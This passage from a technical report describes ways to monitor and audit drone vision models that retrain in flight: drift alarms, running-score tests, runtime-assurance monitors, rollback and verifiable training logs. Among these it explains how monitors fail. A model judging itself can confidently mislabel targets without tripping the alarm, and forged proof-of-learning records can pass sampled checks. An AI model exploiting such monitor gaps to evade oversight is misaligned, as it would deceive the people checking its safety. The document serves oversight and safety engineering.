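Suppose 40 percent of field predictions are uncertain, and 8 percent of predictions on the original images were uncertain but right. The estimated minimum error is then 32 percent. If 12 percent of field predictions are uncertain but right and 10 percent are confident but wrong, the condition holds and the real error is 38 percent. But light fog might make the model less certain about objects it still identifies correctly. If 20 percent of field predictions are uncertain but right and 5 percent are confident but wrong, the condition fails. The real error is then 25 percent, below the estimated minimum, and the alarm may sound without cause.

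Checking the condition requires labels from the field. Schirmer and colleagues had labels for their test images and found that the condition held for adapted models, apart from slight violations early in some tests.

Adaptation also changes how uncertain a model tends to be. Tent trains a model to be confident, so a fixed threshold would flag fewer and fewer predictions. The program therefore runs the new model on 1,000 labelled original images after every update and chooses the threshold that best separates mistakes from correct answers. At 30 images a second, a drone computer would need 33 seconds for this, longer than the time between updates in Remembrall.

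### How quickly the alarm sounded

On photographs with severe added noise, the alarm sounded after fewer than 25 batches for all the adaptation methods in the main comparison. It did not sound on undamaged photographs, or on satellite images where the error rose but stayed within the tolerance.

The researchers also made Tent collapse by setting a very high learning rate. The model soon assigned every image to the same class, and the alarm sounded shortly afterwards. A collapsed model can be very confident, so a measure of uncertainty might have missed the collapse. The labelled images probably prevented this, because a collapsed model gets nearly all of them wrong, which leads the program to choose a threshold that flags almost everything.

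The alarm failed under severe noise for two methods that adapt only the last layer. Both rescale the weights for each class, which makes the uncertainty similar for all images. Schirmer and colleagues got better results by measuring how far an image's features were from the nearest class. A drone that updates its last layer with ordinary gradient steps may not have this problem, but its developer would need to test the alarm with that method.

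The alarm has weaknesses that matter more on a drone than in these tests. Its guarantee assumes independent images, and neighbouring video frames are not independent. Even with independent images, the researchers allowed up to a 20 percent chance of any false alarm. The alarm also uses the model's average error over the whole deployment, so a long period of low error at the start delays it. If the alarm level is 15 percent and the error jumps from 10 to 60 percent after 1,000 batches, the average passes 15 percent only after another 112 batches. With 64 frames in a batch and 30 frames a second, that takes about four minutes, and the statistical safety margin delays the alarm further.

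### A running score

A simpler test divides the flight into ten-second windows and marks each one good or bad. Suppose the requirement allows at most 10 percent of windows to be bad. The software starts a score at 1 and multiplies it after every window. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) gives the factors:

after a bad window: r ÷ p₀

after a good window: (1 − r) ÷ (1 − p₀)

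Here p₀ is the highest permitted rate of bad windows, 0.1, and r is a higher rate that the test should detect. With r at 0.55, each bad window multiplies the score by 5.5 and each good window multiplies it by 0.5. The alarm sounds when the score reaches 100. Three bad windows at the start take the score to 5.5, then 30.25, then about 166, so the third triggers the alarm.

If exactly 10 percent of windows are bad, the average factor is 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1. The score then behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. Someone who starts with 1 euro has at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever reaching 100 euros, because a higher chance would make the game profitable on average. So the chance of a false alarm is at most 1 percent, however long the drone flies. A rule that sounded the alarm after three bad windows in a row would have about a 59 percent chance of a false alarm within 1,000 windows.

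If more than half the windows turn bad at the start of a flight, the alarm usually sounds within a minute or two. The alarm is slower later in the flight, because every good window halves the score. After ten good windows the score is about 0.001, and it takes seven bad windows in a row to reach 100. After a hundred good windows, it takes 44 in a row.

A developer can fix this by keeping the score at 1 or above, so that three bad windows in a row always trigger the alarm, but the 1 percent limit then no longer holds. If 10 percent of windows are bad, a false alarm will occur at least once every 1,110 windows on average, or about every three hours of flying. Schirmer and colleagues suggest a weaker guarantee of this kind where a late alarm is worse than a false one.

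The 1 percent limit holds even if the windows aren't independent, as long as the chance that the next window is bad never exceeds 10 percent, whatever has happened so far in the flight. Suppose 10 percent of windows are bad overall, but after a bad window the chance of another is 60 percent because the drone is circling over the same difficult scene. The chance that the first three windows are all bad is then 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 3.6 percent, which already exceeds the limit.

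### When the adapting model judges itself

The alarm can miss a bad update if the test for bad windows is poorly chosen. Suppose a window counts as bad when the adapting model's average confidence is low. If the model learns to call buses tanks with high confidence, every window counts as good and the score keeps halving. The alarm then misses the error, even though the 1 percent limit on false alarms still holds.

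A model's own errors can also cause constant false alarms. Han and Qu (2026), in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, tested a score of this type on models that forecast series such as electricity use and weather. An adapter corrected the forecasts as the true values arrived, and a monitor with a nominal false-alarm limit of 5 percent tracked the remaining errors. The monitor raised an alarm in at most one of 60 runs on independent artificial data, but in all 135 runs on real data that nobody had tampered with.

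*The Premise Is the Problem* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) identifies one cause of false alarms. Each forecast covered 96 time steps, so consecutive forecasts shared 95 of their true values, and one unusual value affected 96 scores. In a simulation, this overlap alone raised the number of runs with false alarms from two or three to 58 or 59, out of 60. A drone's windows should therefore not share frames, though even separate windows may show the same scene.

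The automatic response to the alarms did more damage. Each alarm made the adapter learn faster and partly reset its estimate of its own uncertainty. On the weather data, the errors of two of the three forecasting models grew out of control in all six runs, and Han and Qu traced this to the reset. A developer therefore has to test both the alarm and what the software does after it.

Han and colleagues also found that adaptation can hide a lasting change. The adapter's errors soon returned to normal, while the frozen model's stayed high. A drone could also run its approved model on every tenth frame, which would add a tenth more inference. Growing disagreement between the two models would then show that something has changed, but not which model is right.

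Labelled approval images stored aboard give a more independent check. In each window, the software could run the adapting model on a few of them and mark the window bad if the model gets too many wrong. To catch mistakes about objects that these images do not show, the drone needs another sensor or an operator who labels a few frames while the radio link lasts.

Each new version of the model is another chance for a false alarm, so frequent updates make false alarms more likely. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026), a study of language models that look up documents, sets a single limit on the chance of a false alarm across many versions. The operator calibrates and certifies each version before use and divides the permitted chance among all the attempts. A ground node could do this, but a drone that changes its model every few seconds could not.

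### A monitor, a switch and a backup

Runtime assurance protects the aircraft without judging whether the model is accurate. A simple, verified monitor overrides a complex component when the aircraft is about to break a safety limit. The standards organisation ASTM describes the design in standard F3269, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). It has four verified parts:

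- An input manager checks the sensor data for impossible or inconsistent values.
- A safety monitor compares the aircraft's behaviour, the complex component's output or both with a trigger threshold.
- A switch passes control to the backup when the monitor orders it.
- The backup, which the standard calls a recovery function, keeps the aircraft within its limits using only checked data.

The threshold must be inside the real limit because recovery takes time. Suppose a drone must stay above 50 metres and is descending at 5 metres a second. If the monitor and switch take half a second to act, the drone loses 2.5 metres before recovery begins. If it can then slow its descent by 5 metres a second every second, it loses another 5² ÷ (2 × 5) = 2.5 metres before it stops descending. The threshold must therefore be at least 55 metres, plus a margin for wind and sensor error.

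This design suits retraining because the standard lets developers upgrade the complex component after the first certification with few changes to the approval. The monitor and backup enforce the same minimum height whatever the vision model's weights are. The standard also warns against using runtime assurance to make up for a poorly designed component.

### Flight tests on a modified F-16

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of runtime assurance on the X-62 VISTA, an F-16 fighter modified for experiments. A human pilot stood in for the unverified component and tried to break the limits. In ASTM's example, a system that stops F-16s from flying into the ground, the pilot is also the unverified component.

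The software repeatedly predicts what would happen if the aircraft began a backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn. It finds the smallest safety margin along the predicted path, h, and mixes the two sets of commands:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command

λ = e^(−βh)

The constant β sets how early the backup begins to take over. Far from any limit, λ is almost zero and the pilot has full control, but λ rises to 1 at the limit, where the backup takes over completely. When βh is 0.7, the pilot and the backup each supply about half the command. ASTM's switch, by contrast, passes on only one source's output at a time.

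In September 2024, the aircraft flew 14 tests with different combinations of limits, including a floor of 18,700 feet (5,700 metres), a ceiling of 22,700 feet (6,900 metres) and a virtual wall. It stayed within these position limits every time. It exceeded the load limit of 4 g by fractions of a g, because the software's model simplifies how the controls respond. The model also ignores wind. When the pilot kept pushing against a height limit, the aircraft bounced gently up and down as control passed back and forth.

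In earlier tests, the same method stopped a four-rotor drone flying at more than 100 kilometres an hour before it crossed a virtual wall. Ancel et al. (2024) report that NASA has flown drones with safety functions that run independently of the unverified autopilot. Cofer's *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* describes a demonstration in which the architecture kept a taxiing aircraft safe despite defects in the neural network steering it.

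### A safe flight to the wrong target

None of these limits concerns what the camera sees. A drone that mistakes a bus for a tank can fly to the bus without crossing any of them, so the backup never takes over. NASA's monitor on the F-15 had the same weakness because it checked the size and speed of the networks' commands rather than the reason for them.

A developer cannot simply add the rule "the target must be a tank", because the monitor has no verified way to identify objects.

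Runtime assurance can still limit the harm from a mistake. The monitor can block a weapon when the drone is outside a permitted area or an operator hasn't sent a confirmation, because software can verify a position or a signed message. But the operator may trust a wrong label on the screen, so the reliability of the confirmation depends on how well the operator can see the object.

### Going back to the approved model

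The approved model can serve as a backup for the vision system, but it rarely qualifies as a recovery function in ASTM's sense, because few developers could verify a neural network to the level this requires. A drone that steers by its camera therefore also needs a manoeuvre that works without any detector, such as climbing and holding its position.

Drones seldom lack the storage for a spare model, since a copy of YOLOv8 nano takes only 10.7 MB and even the nano-drone has room for a spare last layer. The software can switch to the spare faster if it is kept in working memory than if it has to be loaded from permanent storage. The software must also restore everything else that affects the output, including the stored averages in the normalisation layers, the quantisation settings, the confidence threshold and any prompt.

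An alarm does not show that restoring the approved model would help. If the adapted detector misses 20 percent of vehicles in snow and the approved one misses 30 percent, an alarm set at a 15 percent miss rate is right to go off, but restoring the approved weights would make the drone miss more vehicles.

Adapting a model during use helped in one study and hurt in another. When Schirmer and colleagues gradually increased the noise in photographs, the model that Tent adapted made fewer errors than the frozen one. In Han and colleagues' forecasting study, an adapter that received the true values only when they would arrive in real use did worse than the frozen model in 29 of 30 comparisons. Forecasting differs from vision, but the result shows that an adapter can make predictions worse even when it learns from correct answers.

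An operator can tell which model is better on a particular flight by looking at images on which the two disagree. Suppose the drone sends 20 such images from separate scenes, with one model right in each, and the operator finds that the adapted model is right in only five. If the models were equally good, a result this poor would occur about 2 percent of the time, so the drone should switch back to the approved model. Without a radio link, the safer rule is to switch back only if the drone is still in conditions for which the approved model passed its tests, and otherwise to stop steering by vision.

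Once the drone has gone back to the approved weights, it should keep them and stop learning until it lands. ASTM warns against frequent switching, and a sudden change of model can make the box around a tracked object jump. Staying with one model also prevents the repeated responses that harmed Han and Qu's forecasts. A periodic reset, by contrast, restores the weights on a schedule and lets learning continue.

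### What an investigator needs

If a bad update causes an accident, an investigator will want to run the training again and see where it went wrong. That requires:

- the starting weights, including the stored averages in the normalisation layers;
- the images or features used for training, with their labels and, if another model supplied the labels, that model's version;
- the order of the data, the division into batches and any random changes to the images;
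- the random seeds, the learning rate and the optimiser's state, meaning the values it carries from one step to the next;
- the versions of the training code and its libraries, and the type of processor;
- the resulting weights after conversion for the drone's computer, and the times when they were in use.

The investigator also has to know that nobody altered these files afterwards. The drone can compute a hash of each file, then hash the results in pairs, repeating until a single hash remains. This structure is called a Merkle tree, and a change to any file changes the final hash. The drone signs that hash with a secret key and sends it to the ground. A valid signature shows which key signed the record and that the files still match it. Someone who controls the drone's software can still sign a false record, so the signature does not prove that the record is true.

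### Why a replay may not match

Even with a complete record, a second training run may produce slightly different weights. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of additions matters. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits gets 100 if it starts with 100 and adds 0.4 twice, because it rounds 100.4 to 100 each time. If it adds the two 0.4s first and then adds 100, it gets 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

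A graphics processor splits a long sum among many small cores, and their results can arrive in a different order on each run, which can change the total slightly. These differences can grow over many training steps, so the hashes of an honest original run and an honest replay may not match.

Developers can often force a fixed order of operations, though this usually slows training. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) also records how the first computer rounded its results, so that a different type of graphics processor can round them the same way. The method gave identical results on three types of Nvidia processor. If two parties still disagree, they compare hashes from the middle of the training, then from the middle of the half where the difference arose, and so on. For 1,000 training steps, they can find the step where they diverged in about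 ten comparisons.

### Proving that the training took place as stated

Proof of learning is a record meant to convince an outsider that someone carried out a particular training run. *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) introduced the idea, partly to settle disputes over who owns a model. The trainer saves intermediate weights and notes which data was used between them, and a verifier checks the record by repeating some of the steps. Researchers later showed that a cheat can produce convincing false records with little computation, according to *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024).

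Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, tested a recent version on networks with 100,000 to 500,000 weights, about the size of the nano-drone's. The trainer divides the run into segments of 50 steps and commits to hashes of the saved weights. The verifier then picks ten segments at random, repeats them and calculates

replay error = distance between replayed and recorded weights ÷ distance the weights moved in the replay

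The verifier sets the tolerance by replaying honest training. For the image classifier, rounding differences made some tolerances so high that a recorded result could be wrong by up to 84% of the segment's movement and still pass.

The full check rejected every run in which the trainer had corrupted the labels or tampered with the gradients throughout. When the trainer had invented only a tenth of the run, 31 to 47 percent of the false records passed, because the ten segments checked often did not include the invented part. Checking 29 segments would catch 95 percent of such runs. A trainer who altered a single segment had a 1.5 to 12 percent chance of being caught.

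Field updates are short enough to avoid this sampling problem. Remembrall makes 120 updates an hour, most of which take two to six seconds, so an investigator with the same kind of computer could replay an hour's training in 4 to 12 minutes. Repeating Nguyen and colleagues' ten segments took less than 1.5 seconds, though on a powerful server processor.

A successful replay shows that the drone followed its procedure, but not that the procedure produced a good model. Nguyen and colleagues caught corrupted labels because their verifier had the correct data. If a drone films a decoy and nobody tampers with the data, but the teacher model labels the decoy a tank, the replay uses the same image and label and confirms the bad update, so a person still has to look at the images.

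### When the drone does not come back

A loitering munition destroys its own records when it strikes, and any drone may crash or be captured, so only the records a drone has already sent are sure to remain available.

Suppose a 10.7 MB detector updates 120 times an hour. Sending one hour's versions at one megabit per second takes almost three hours. Their hashes total less than 4 kB and take a fraction of a second to send, but nobody can recover the weights from a hash. If the drone burns, the hashes prove only that certain versions existed.

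Updating only the last layer makes a useful record much smaller. At the same speed, the nano-drone could send its 512 feature lists and new last-layer weights in about eight seconds. The labels or motion data would add little to that. An investigator could then repeat the update, because the approved weights from before the update are already on the ground. The features would not show what the camera saw, so the drone should also send a few of the images that influenced the update most.

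Jamming can block even this, and a transmission may reveal where the drone is. An armed force could bar a drone from using new weights to guide a weapon until operators on the ground confirm that they have received the record. A drone that has lost contact would then have to keep its approved model, even though it may be flying where that model works worst. If the drone struck the wrong object, investigators would at least know which weights it had used and could test them on similar images.
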